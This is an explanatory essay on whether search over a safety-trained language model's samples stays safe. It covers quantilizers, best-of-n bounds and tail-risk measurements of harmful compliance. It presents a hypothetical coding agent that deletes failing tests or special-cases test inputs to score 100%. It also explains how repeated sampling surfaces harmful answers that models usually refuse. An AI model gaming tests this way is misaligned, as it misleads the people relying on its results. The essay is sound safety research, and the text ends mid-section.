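# Does a language-model proposer keep search within its trained values?

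## How a language model and an evaluator search together

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Chatbots and coding assistants produce their answers by sampling continuations according to those probabilities. Many AI systems sample several outputs, score them with a second program, and use the one that scores best. In such a system, the language model is the proposer, the scoring program is the evaluator, and each output to be scored is a candidate, whether it is a single step, a whole plan or a finished program.

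This arrangement matters for AI safety because the proposer is usually a safety-trained model, one that its developer has trained further to refuse harmful requests and behave as the developer intends. The search only picks from what the model proposes, but whether that makes the search about as safe as the model depends on the probabilities the model assigns to different outputs and on how selection changes them.

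### Probabilities and safety training

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, whose scores of 3, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The system picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

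The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Token-level detail is often unnecessary, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) treats a model as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over complete responses. The proposer's distribution for a given prompt, before any selection, is called the base distribution. The same model has a different base distribution for each prompt.

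The softmax never returns a probability of exactly zero, because e raised to any power is greater than zero. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. For a model that uses the plain softmax, the support contains every string of tokens that fits within the system's length limit, even gibberish and text the developer would strongly object to. Most of these strings lie in the tail, the outputs that are possible but very unlikely. Any particular long text is improbable, so it is generally more useful to measure the total probability of a kind of output, such as all answers that comply with a certain harmful request.

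Safety training changes a model's weights, the numbers from which it computes every score. The developer takes a model that has already learned to continue text and trains it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it is likely to refuse a harmful request and unlikely to comply. This does not produce a list of forbidden outputs that a programmer could check a candidate against. A company may also filter the model's text with a separate program, but this does not change the base distribution. Because the trained model still ends in a softmax, the outputs it usually refuses to produce keep some probability. That probability varies with the model and the prompt, and has to be measured.

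### Three ways to search

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Suppose a programmer gives one a project with 40 automated tests, three of which fail, and tells it to make the test suite pass. The evaluator runs the suite and returns the share of tests that pass. Three candidate patches all score 100%. The first repairs the faulty function. The second makes the function return the expected answers for the inputs in the tests and wrong answers for all others. The third deletes the three failing tests.

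A test suite is only one kind of evaluator. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) also lists proof checkers, which can verify mathematical arguments automatically, and reward models, which are trained to predict the quality of an answer and are used for tasks that have no automatic check. Sometimes the evaluator is a second language model. In each case, the proposer generates candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the search keeps only some of them. The proposer's weights stay fixed throughout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this search resembles reinforcement learning, though it is not training, because it looks through possible courses of action and selects those with high reward.

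The simplest version is best-of-n. The agent writes n complete patches, each from the same prompt and without reference to the others. The evaluator runs the test suite on every one, and the system keeps the patch with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} V(y)$$

where V(y) is the evaluator's score for candidate y. Selection happens once, at the end. The number n can be large: Yu and colleagues ran the method on mathematics and reasoning problems with up to 512 samples per question.

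In tree search, the evaluator scores work before it is complete. The agent proposes several first steps, perhaps different edits to the faulty function. The evaluator scores the project after each one, and the search extends only the promising branches, so it favors a branch that passes 38 tests over one that passes 37. A common variant is beam search, which *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes as keeping the top N partial chains of reasoning, ranked by the accumulated scores of their steps. One method in that paper's comparison uses a separate running score to guide unfinished answers and applies the final verifier only to completed ones, while the paper's own method also applies the final verifier to unfinished answers. In both methods, selection happens many times within a single answer, and each later step starts from a position that the evaluator helped to choose.

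Evolutionary search also shows the proposer its own earlier successes. The proposer writes a batch of patches, and the evaluator scores them. The system puts the better-scoring patches into a new prompt and asks for improved versions, or "mutations", which the evaluator scores in turn. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle in AlphaEvolve, which searches for mathematical constructions by rewriting programs. If a patch that special-cases one test input scores well in the first round, the prompt for the second round contains that code. This changes the base distribution even though the model's weights stay the same.

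### Sampling settings

Settings outside the model's weights partly determine how much of the tail the candidates can come from. The best known is temperature, a number by which the system divides every score before applying the softmax. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Truncation Blind Spot* that temperature rescales probabilities without removing anything from the set of tokens that can be sampled.

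Truncated sampling does remove some tokens from consideration. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The settings have the following effects on the three-token example.

| Setting | a | b | c |
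|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.7 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Other rules set a minimum probability for each token. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes two of them. Epsilon sampling drops tokens below a fixed probability, and min-p sampling drops tokens below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability.

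Truncation rules remove tokens based on probability alone, regardless of whether they are harmful. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example in which GPT-2, an early language model, assigns a probability of 0.96 to "is" as the word after "My name". Top-p at 0.95 therefore keeps only "is" and discards "was", which is also good English. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale by checking which tokens in human-written text five open models could have produced under common settings. Top-k with k = 10 made about 18% of the human choices unreachable, compared with about 8% for k = 50 or top-p at 0.9.

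The same arithmetic can help safety by accident. If a model gives a probability of 97% to a token that opens a refusal, top-p at 0.95 removes every other opening. But truncation applies to one token at a time, and an answer can be rare without containing any very rare token. Top-k at 50 and top-p at 0.95 would almost always exclude a single token with a probability of one in a million, but neither would exclude an equally rare outcome produced by six successive choices that each had a probability of one in ten.

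Whoever builds the search may not control these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to its Claude Haiku 5.5 model can fail if they set temperature, top-p or top-k, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page says that parameter support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. With such models, the provider decides how sampling works, and an outsider may be unable to tell outputs with zero probability from rare ones.

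### Measuring what selection changes

Choosing among a model's samples changes which outputs are likely. Yu and colleagues observe that as n grows, the response that best-of-n selects can differ substantially from a typical sample from the model. Two standard quantities measure the size of this change.

The likelihood ratio belongs to a particular output or kind of output. It is the probability of that output after selection divided by its probability under the base distribution. Suppose the bug in the coding example is hard, so that the agent's honest patches always leave one test failing. Suppose also that 1% of its patches delete the failing tests and score 100%. For simplicity, let these be the only two outcomes. Under best-of-n with n = 10, the system uses a deletion whenever at least one turns up among the ten samples. The probability of that is

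$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096.$$

The likelihood ratio for deleting tests is 0.096 / 0.01, or about 9.6. For honest patches it is 0.904 / 0.99, or about 0.91. The model has not changed, but the system as a whole deletes tests in nearly one run out of ten, compared with one out of a hundred for a single draw.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) condenses the whole change into one number. Write P for the base distribution and Q for the distribution after selection. The divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from Q, of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

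$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0. In the example, the divergence is 0.096 × ln 9.6 + 0.904 × ln 0.91, or about 0.13 nats. It is small despite a nearly tenfold rise in deleted tests because it is an average over outcomes, and deleted tests still make up less than a tenth of them. A low KL divergence is therefore compatible with a large change in how often something rare happens.

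Best-of-n can select only outputs that the proposer has a nonzero probability of sampling. If truncation had set the probability of deleting tests to exactly zero, no value of n would have produced a deletion. Selection can, however, make a possible output much more likely, and an untruncated softmax gives every output a nonzero probability.

The premise that every candidate comes from the model holds fully for best-of-n. In tree search, the model writes every step but continues from prefixes that the evaluator let through. The premise holds even less well for some evolutionary methods. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds new candidates by joining the beginning of one to the end of another, transplanting a step or deleting one. A program makes these changes when the steps have clear boundaries, and the model is prompted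 to make them when direct edits would make no sense. When a program makes them, the model has written every piece of the new candidate, but the whole is not a sample from the model. Xu and colleagues add these operations because ordinary sampling stays, with high probability, inside a narrow band of typical outputs, and their analysis suggests that spliced candidates can fall outside it.

In most systems, the proposer writes each candidate from start to finish, without such splicing. The hope is that this keeps the search safe. The theory of quantilizers, procedures that pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution, develops a similar idea more carefully. For ordinary systems, the question is whether a search whose candidates all come from the model chooses outcomes that the model's training would lead it to produce.

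## The argument that the proposer keeps search within its values

The case for trusting such a search starts from a comparison. A search over every possible string of text would eventually reach outputs that exploit some flaw in the evaluator, however strange or harmful they were. A search over a language model's own suggestions mostly covers text of the kind the model usually writes, and safety training has changed what it usually writes. Set out in steps, the argument is:

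1. Safety training has made the proposer unlikely to generate harmful candidates.
2. Every candidate that the evaluator scores is a sample from the proposer.
3. The evaluator ranks the candidates and cannot write or change them.
4. Whatever the search selects is therefore something that the proposer would have produced itself.
5. The search is therefore about as safe as the proposer.

In best-of-n, the proposer does generate all the candidates, and the evaluator only ranks them. But the phrase "would have produced" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity affects the conclusion.

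### Three meanings of "confined"

The claim that a search stays within the proposer's values may mean only that the model can produce the selected output, which is to say that the output lies in the support of the base distribution. Best-of-n always meets this condition, but unless sampling is truncated, the condition excludes almost no outputs.

A more demanding meaning is that the search selects the kinds of output the model often produces on that prompt. Selection can make this false. The coding agent that deletes failing tests in 1% of its patches will delete them in more than 99% of runs under best-of-500, although each patch the model writes still has a 1% chance of deleting them.

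In the most demanding sense, an output is within the model's values if the model would approve of it when shown the whole output and its foreseeable effects. Writing a patch and judging one involve different prompts, and so different base distributions, so whether a model approves of a patch can differ from how likely it is to write it. The model might delete failing tests once in a hundred attempts, yet answer nearly every time it is asked that this is not an acceptable way to make a suite pass. It might also find an elegant repair only once in ten thousand attempts and approve of it immediately. Finding rare good outputs like that repair is the main reason to search, so a developer cannot get safety simply by requiring the selected output to be likely.

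The numbered argument establishes that the selected output is possible for the model. The conclusion that the search is about as safe as the model requires one of the other two meanings, and the premises don't establish either.

Putting numbers on the premises gives a much better argument:

1. On a given prompt, harmful candidates have a total probability of at most p under the base distribution.
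2. The system draws n complete candidates independently from that distribution, and the evaluator selects one of them, once.
3. The probability that the selected candidate is harmful is therefore at most n times p, however bad the evaluator is.
4. If p is far below 1/n, the search is therefore unlikely to select a harmful candidate.

This version is valid. It concerns what is likely, not what the model would approve. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require trusting the evaluator, which is often the least reliable part of the system. But it requires a value for p, and it applies only to a search that selects once among whole candidates.

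### Who argues something close to this

On AI safety forums, several writers have described sampling from a trusted language model as a practical way to build a quantilizer. One proposes training a model that one believes to be safe, drawing samples to estimate what score marks the top few percent, and then sampling until an output beats that score. This writer adds that taking the best of N samples is simpler and almost as good. Another suggests using a model trained only to predict text, before any reinforcement learning, but expects it to perform too poorly to be useful. Both explicitly make trust in the model a condition, and neither offers sampling as a reason to trust a model that one would otherwise doubt.

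The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach a more optimistic conclusion with a different argument in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. They discuss language agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to form plans and that store their goals, beliefs and plans as readable text. They argue that such agents are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning, and that developing them should cut the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by about a factor of ten. Starting from an estimate of roughly 10%, they calculate probabilities of 1.9% and 0.05% under two readings of their argument.

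Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2017 experiment in which researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The researchers rewarded the height of the red brick's underside, and the robot learned to flip the brick over. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a person can tell a language agent in English to put the red brick on the blue one, and that a model like GPT-4 has enough common sense not to treat flipping it as a good plan. They also note that people can read the agent's plans, and suggest that a second model could grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and the system could block any plan that fails.

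These are claims about what a language model will usually plan when given a sensible goal. They do not depend on a trusted base distribution or on choosing among many samples, and the second model in the proposal acts as a veto. In the Lego case, choosing among samples can make a rare plan much more common. Suppose the model proposes flipping the brick in one plan out of a thousand, and a developer generates 100 plans and keeps the one that puts the red brick's underside highest. If flipping scores best, the system will flip the brick in about 9.5% of runs. The model's common sense is intact, but the developer's selection rule has restored the faulty reward that the English instruction had replaced.

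### Taylor's quantilizer

The mathematics behind the better argument comes from Jessica Taylor, who introduced quantilizers in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI. Taylor was concerned about agents that maximize a score. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The score leaves out something people care about, and a strong enough maximizer may find an action that scores well because it harms what was left out.

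A quantilizer uses a base distribution γ over actions, a score U to rank them, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. Taylor suggested choosing a γ that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer ranks all actions by score, keeps the best ones until they account for 10% of the probability under γ, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1, it samples from γ. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability under γ.

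Written as a formula, the probability Q(a) that a quantilizer takes action a is

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the cutoff}\\ 1-\sum_{b \text{ above}}\gamma(b)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is the action at the cutoff}\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it.}\end{cases}$$

The middle line is needed because the top 10% may end partway through an action's share of the probability. That action gets the remaining probability.

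The safety properties all follow from one inequality:

$$Q(a)\le\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Actions above the cutoff become exactly 1/q times as likely, and actions below it get zero probability. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof for the action at the cutoff, which gets the remaining probability. That action and everything above it have a total base probability of at least q, so the remainder is at most the action's own base probability divided by q.

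Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning the harm that the score does not measure, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of drawing an action from the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, for every non-negative cost function, including ones that nobody has thought of. To keep expected harm low, we only need to know that the base distribution does little harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

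In the coding agent example, a patch that deletes tests has a hidden cost of 1 and an honest patch has a hidden cost of 0. If deletions make up 1% of the model's patches, the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of 0.01, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected hidden cost of at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. Deletions outscore honest patches here, so the top tenth of the distribution contains all of the deletions, and the quantilizer reaches this limit by drawing a deletion one time in ten. With q = 0.01, the top fraction contains only deletions, and the quantilizer does no better than a maximizer. If the evaluator had ranked deletions last, the expected cost at q = 0.1 would have been zero, and if its scores had been unrelated to deletions, the expected cost would have stayed at 0.01.

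A base cost of 0.01 could also come from a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 10,000. The quantilizer would then have at most a one-in-100,000 chance of that loss, so its expected cost would again be at most 0.1. The theorem gives the same bound in both situations, though someone deciding whether to run the system might not consider them equivalent.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected score of any procedure that keeps the expected hidden cost within 1/q times the base cost for every non-negative cost function.

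The proof first shows that any procedure that keeps the guarantee must give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Suppose that a procedure S takes some action a* with a probability greater than γ(a*)/q. The cost function could assign 1/γ(a*) to a* and zero to every other action. The base distribution would then have an expected cost of exactly 1, and S would have one greater than 1/q, which breaks the guarantee. Given these caps, a procedure gets the highest expected score by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a quantilizer.

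The same reasoning counts against some apparently cautious alternatives. A designer might score each action by its usefulness minus a penalty for being improbable, then take the action with the highest score. Carey points out that this algorithm still settles on a single action. If the space of actions is continuous and each action has a base probability of zero, the possible loss has no limit. The effect is similar with a large but finite number of actions. If a thousand patches are equally likely and the system always uses the same one, that patch becomes a thousand times more likely, and being ordinary doesn't guarantee anything about its hidden cost.

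In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare using a quantilizer to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples, whereas a strong optimizer might choose only among bad ones. They also use the bound to set the quantilizer's fraction. If the average error under the trusted distribution is at most c, and the largest acceptable error is r, the quantilizer should use the top fraction c/r. With c = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is the top tenth.

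### The same bound for best-of-n

Best-of-n obeys an almost identical rule, which is what makes the theory relevant to ordinary AI systems. If harmful candidates have a total probability p, the search can select one only if at least one turns up among the n samples. The probability of that is

$$1-(1-p)^n\;\le\;np,$$

because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. In the worst case, where the evaluator scores every harmful candidate above every harmless one, the left side is the exact probability that the search selects a harmful candidate. An evaluator that marks harmful candidates down does better, and can make the search safer than a single sample from the model.

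The bound also holds for each output separately. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training a model to imitate its own best-of-n results, derives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given output y:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y)=\gamma(y)\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{<}(y)^{\,i-1}\,p_{\le}(y)^{\,n-i}.$$

Here p_< is the probability that one sample scores lower than y, and p_≤ is the probability that it scores no higher than y. Each term in the sum covers the case in which y first appears as sample number i and no sample scores higher. Each of the n terms is a product of probabilities and so is at most 1, so no output becomes more than n times as likely as it was in a single sample. This is the quantilizer's inequality with n in place of 1/q, and it gives the same kind of bound on expected hidden cost, so best-of-10 has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of a single sample.

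Best-of-n and the quantilizer distribute the extra probability differently. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) represents the possible outputs as segments of a line from 0 to 1, arranged from lowest to highest score, with each segment as long as its output is probable. Sampling from the model is then the same as choosing a random point on the line, and best-of-n chooses n random points and keeps the one farthest to the right. If no single output takes up much of the line, an output at position u becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The table compares the two methods when both have a cap of ten.

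| Rank of the output under the base distribution | Likelihood ratio, quantilizer with q = 0.1 | Likelihood ratio, best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0 | 0.02 |
| 85th percentile | 0 | 2.3 |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 6.3 |
| 99th percentile | 10 | 9.1 |
| Very top | 10 | 10 |

On average, the quantilizer's output ranks at the 95th percentile and best-of-10's at about the 91st. Taylor's theorem implies that the quantilizer should rank higher, since it is the optimal method under the cap that both share. The two methods are equally risky for outputs at the extreme top of the ranking.

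A developer can build an exact quantilizer by rejection sampling, which means drawing candidates one at a time and accepting or rejecting each. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) states the general condition, which is that no output can be more than M times as likely under the target distribution as under the base distribution. If each sample is then accepted with a probability equal to its likelihood ratio divided by M, the accepted samples follow the target exactly. For a quantilizer, M is 1/q, and the rule accepts every candidate above the cutoff score, rejects every candidate below it, and may accept only some of those at the cutoff. With q = 0.1, this takes ten draws on average, and the chance of finding nothing acceptable in 50 draws is about half a percent. The developer needs to know the cutoff, and estimating it takes further samples.

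If the target distribution requires more than an M-fold increase in some output, the same procedure cuts off the excess. A search with a limited number of samples therefore cannot concentrate on a very rare output as completely as an unrestricted maximizer would, and that part of the intuition behind the original argument is sound.

How useful the bound is depends on p and n. With p at one in a million and n at 100, the chance of selecting a harmful candidate is at most one in 10,000. With p at 1% and the same n, the bound is 1, which is uninformative, and the worst-case probability is about 63%. These figures are for a single search. A company that ran a million searches of 100 samples each, with p at one in a million, could expect up to 100 harmful selections, compared with about one if each search took a single sample.

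### What the guarantees require

The most important requirement is a trustworthy base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post from 2022, describes the base distribution as a set of outputs that people think are "normal" or "unlikely to lead to doom", and adds that one should be able to sample from it many times without hitting a bad output. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such a distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. In the argument about language models, safety training is supposed to produce the distribution. Estimating its average error requires measurements on the prompts that the search will use.

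How well a quantilizer is restrained depends on which actions are unusual under its base distribution, γ. MIRI considers the objection that an agent content with a good enough result might build a maximizer to do the work. It answers that a quantilizer will tend to avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is a bizarre action under γ. That may well be true when γ describes a human office worker, but a coding agent routinely writes and runs programs that search for the best value of something, so the base distribution gives less protection. Demski and Garrabrant raise the related concern that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to build the same restraint into agents it creates.

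Hidden costs must also never be negative, which means the score must not leave out any benefits. Suppose that half of the actions in the base distribution have an unmeasured benefit of 10, and the other half have an unmeasured cost of 10.02. The average hidden cost is then 0.01, the same as for the coding agent. If the top tenth by score all come from the costly half, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is 10.02, about a thousand times the base cost rather than ten times, because selection has removed the benefits that offset the harm. MIRI lists among the known weaknesses of quantilizers that they behave poorly when "ordinary" actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

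Finally, the system must select only once, among whole actions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, because the caps multiply. Two selections in a row, each with a cap of 10, can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely, so searches that select at every step have a serious problem.

### When quantilizing beats imitating or maximizing

Carey asked how far Taylor's result extends under a different assumption about hidden costs. In Carey's setup, the true value of an action is its explicit score plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. The designer supplies demonstrations of the task, which serve as the base distribution, and assumes that their average hidden reward is at least −k, because a teacher may forget to mention something in the instructions but should at least get it right when demonstrating. Carey compared three strategies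 by their worst possible average performance under this assumption. Imitating means sampling from the base distribution, maximizing means taking the action with the highest explicit score, and quantilizing lies between them.

| What the designer knows about the hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0, may be arbitrarily low | Quantilizing | Average score of the top fraction q, minus k/q |
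| Never below −c, may be arbitrarily high | Maximizing or imitating, whichever figure is larger | Highest score minus c, or average base score minus k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating | Average base score minus k |

The first case is Taylor's original one. Carey extended it slightly to hidden rewards with some positive upper limit, which lowers the guarantee but leaves quantilizing the best choice. In the second case, the worst possible loss is limited, so a designer should either take the highest-scoring action and accept a loss of up to c, or stay with the demonstrations, with no reason to choose a compromise between the two. In the third case, any departure from the demonstrations could be arbitrarily bad, and a quantilizer with q below 1 has no guarantee.

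The test-suite example belongs in the first case if the score's only flaw is that it can rate a bad patch too highly. That seems true of many narrow coding tasks. It is much less plausible for an agent that manages a project for months, where the score will miss large benefits as well as large harms. The conditions for a guarantee are therefore least likely to hold for the systems where people would most like one.

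Even in the first case, someone has to choose q. Suppose that k is 0.01, and that the average score is 0.50 for all the model's outputs, 0.90 for the top tenth and 0.95 for the top hundredth. Imitating guarantees 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49. Quantilizing with q = 0.1 guarantees 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, but with q = 0.01 the guarantee drops to 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. Stronger selection raises the guarantee only while the score rises faster than the allowance for hidden cost. If the model's outputs all scored about the same, imitation would have the best guarantee.

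Carey also tested the idea in three simulated environments, each with a score that differed from the designer's aim. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right when the aim was to reach the finish line. In Hopper, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward when the aim was to keep moving without falling. In Video Pinball, it was the ordinary game score, which the designer did not want players to earn by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The demonstrations were recordings of people playing, from 380 for Video Pinball to 3,835 for Hopper. Carey trained neural networks to imitate either all the recordings or only the top-scoring fraction, and compared them with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the score.

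In all three environments, the maximizing agents obtained high scores but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of Hopper recordings also did substantially better than plain imitation, but larger fractions brought little improvement, and in the other two environments the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only Pinball met the conditions of Taylor's theorem, and quantilizing did not work best there. Carey gives two possible reasons why practice might depart from theory: the networks learned from a limited set of recordings, not from the full base distribution, and they only approximated the distribution they were supposed to follow. Both reasons would also apply to a quantilizer made by training a language model on its best outputs, but neither would apply to one that uses rejection sampling with the right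 cutoff.

The experiments used small networks and simple games, so they are weak evidence about language models. They do fit the theory on one relevant point, which is that limited selection was safer than maximizing a flawed score but not reliably safer, or even better, than no selection.

### Safer than a maximizer, or as safe as the model

The same distinction divided the participants in the discussion under the 2022 post. The post describes a model trained on human writing and prompted for what a good person would do in a given task. A single sample is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to try to take over the world, and about as unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, since both are rare under the base distribution. Sampling many times and keeping the best output makes the system more capable by selecting less typical outputs. The author worries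 that the model might produce these by writing as a deceptive AI pretending to be an exceptionally able biologist, rather than as a real biologist. The author concludes that more filtering makes the system less safe, and that quantilizers therefore do not make generative models much more useful for alignment.

One reader accepted this but said it missed the purpose of quantilizers. The reader argued that they are supposed to be safer than systems that optimize without a generative model, rather than to make a generative model safer, and only when the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough to do the task. The reader also expected the statistical penalty from filtering to be fairly unimportant in practice, and worried more that the training distribution might not be safe to begin with. The author agreed that this was a good point but remained skeptical that anyone could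 put a useful bound on the penalty.

The two sides compared search with different things, and each was right about its own comparison. Selecting among a trusted model's samples is safer than maximizing the same flawed score over all possible outputs, but it can be 1/q or n times as harmful as taking one sample. The argument that the proposer keeps search within its values depends on the second comparison, because it concludes that the search is about as safe as the model. Taylor's theorems support that conclusion only where harmful outputs are so rare that multiplying their probability by n still leaves it negligible.

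## How often safety-trained models produce what they usually refuse

The bound on best-of-n needs a value for p, the probability that a single candidate is harmful. Most safety tests do not provide one. A typical test sends a model many different harmful requests, takes one or a few answers to each, and reports how many the model refused. A model that complies once in a thousand tries will usually pass. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sent each request to each model thousands of times.

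### One request, 10,000 answers

The researchers took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. One asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around safety training. Five open models trained to refuse such requests answered each one 10,000 times at temperature 1. Each model also answered each request once with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Another language model, trained to judge harm, scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

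| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so it does not measure how often answers were harmful. It does show that a single answer is a poor guide to what a model can produce. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B both gave almost no harmful answers on the greedy test, but under repeated sampling Llama gave them on about four times as many requests as Olmo. The two models are similar in size, so size does not explain the gap. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but with more once each request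 had about 1,000 samples.

In 10,000 samples per request, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to 82% of requests, and Phi-4 gave none to 73%. This is good evidence that the probability of a harmful answer to those requests is small, but it does not show that the probability is negligible. A harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 samples, and one with a probability of one in 100,000 has a 90% chance. At 95% confidence, 10,000 samples without a harmful answer rule out only probabilities above about three in 10,000. A search that draws ten candidates is therefore unlikely to find a harmful answer to one of these requests, but a search that draws 10,000 could still find one.

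Judging errors could also inflate these figures, because one answer wrongly flagged as harmful is enough for a request to be counted. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even for a model that always refused. Olmo-3-7B had only 17.9% of its requests flagged, so if errors were spread evenly over requests, the judge could not have wrongly flagged more than about one refusal in 50,000. Errors at that rate could account for all of Olmo's figure but for less than a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's, unless the judge was much worse at reading Llama's answers.

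### Estimating what is too rare to count

Counting harmful answers becomes expensive as they become rarer. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the chance of rare events. They sample from a related model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the difference. Each harmful answer counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

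$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i)}{R(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

Here P is the base distribution of the model under test, R is the distribution of the less safe model, k is the number of samples, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 100 of 500 samples from the less safe model are harmful, and that the model under test was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/2,000, so the 100 add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of one harmful answer in 10,000. Drawing 500 samples directly from the model under test would most likely have produced no harmful answers.

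On the StrongREJECT requests, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. The method requires the probability of each answer under both models, and Angell and colleagues needed the weights to build the less safe one, so an outsider cannot apply it in this form to a closed model. It can also underestimate very small probabilities, because a limited sample will usually miss the original model's harmful answers if the less safe model rarely writes them. Some of the estimates are as small as five in a trillion, too small to check by ordinary sampling.

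*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) avoids this uncertainty in one direction by proving a minimum for the probability that a model answers a prompt harmfully. It treats all the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token. A program searches part of the tree for text that already counts as harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because the program never counts a branch twice and leaves out everything it has not explored. The program uses a rule of thumb to choose where to search first, and a poor rule would make the minimum less informative but not wrong.

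The researchers tried four prompts on two models, with a budget of about 1,000 tokens each time. The table gives their results at temperature 1, with sampling restricted to the 20 most probable tokens at each step. The last column gives the 95% confidence upper limit from ordinary sampling with the same budget.

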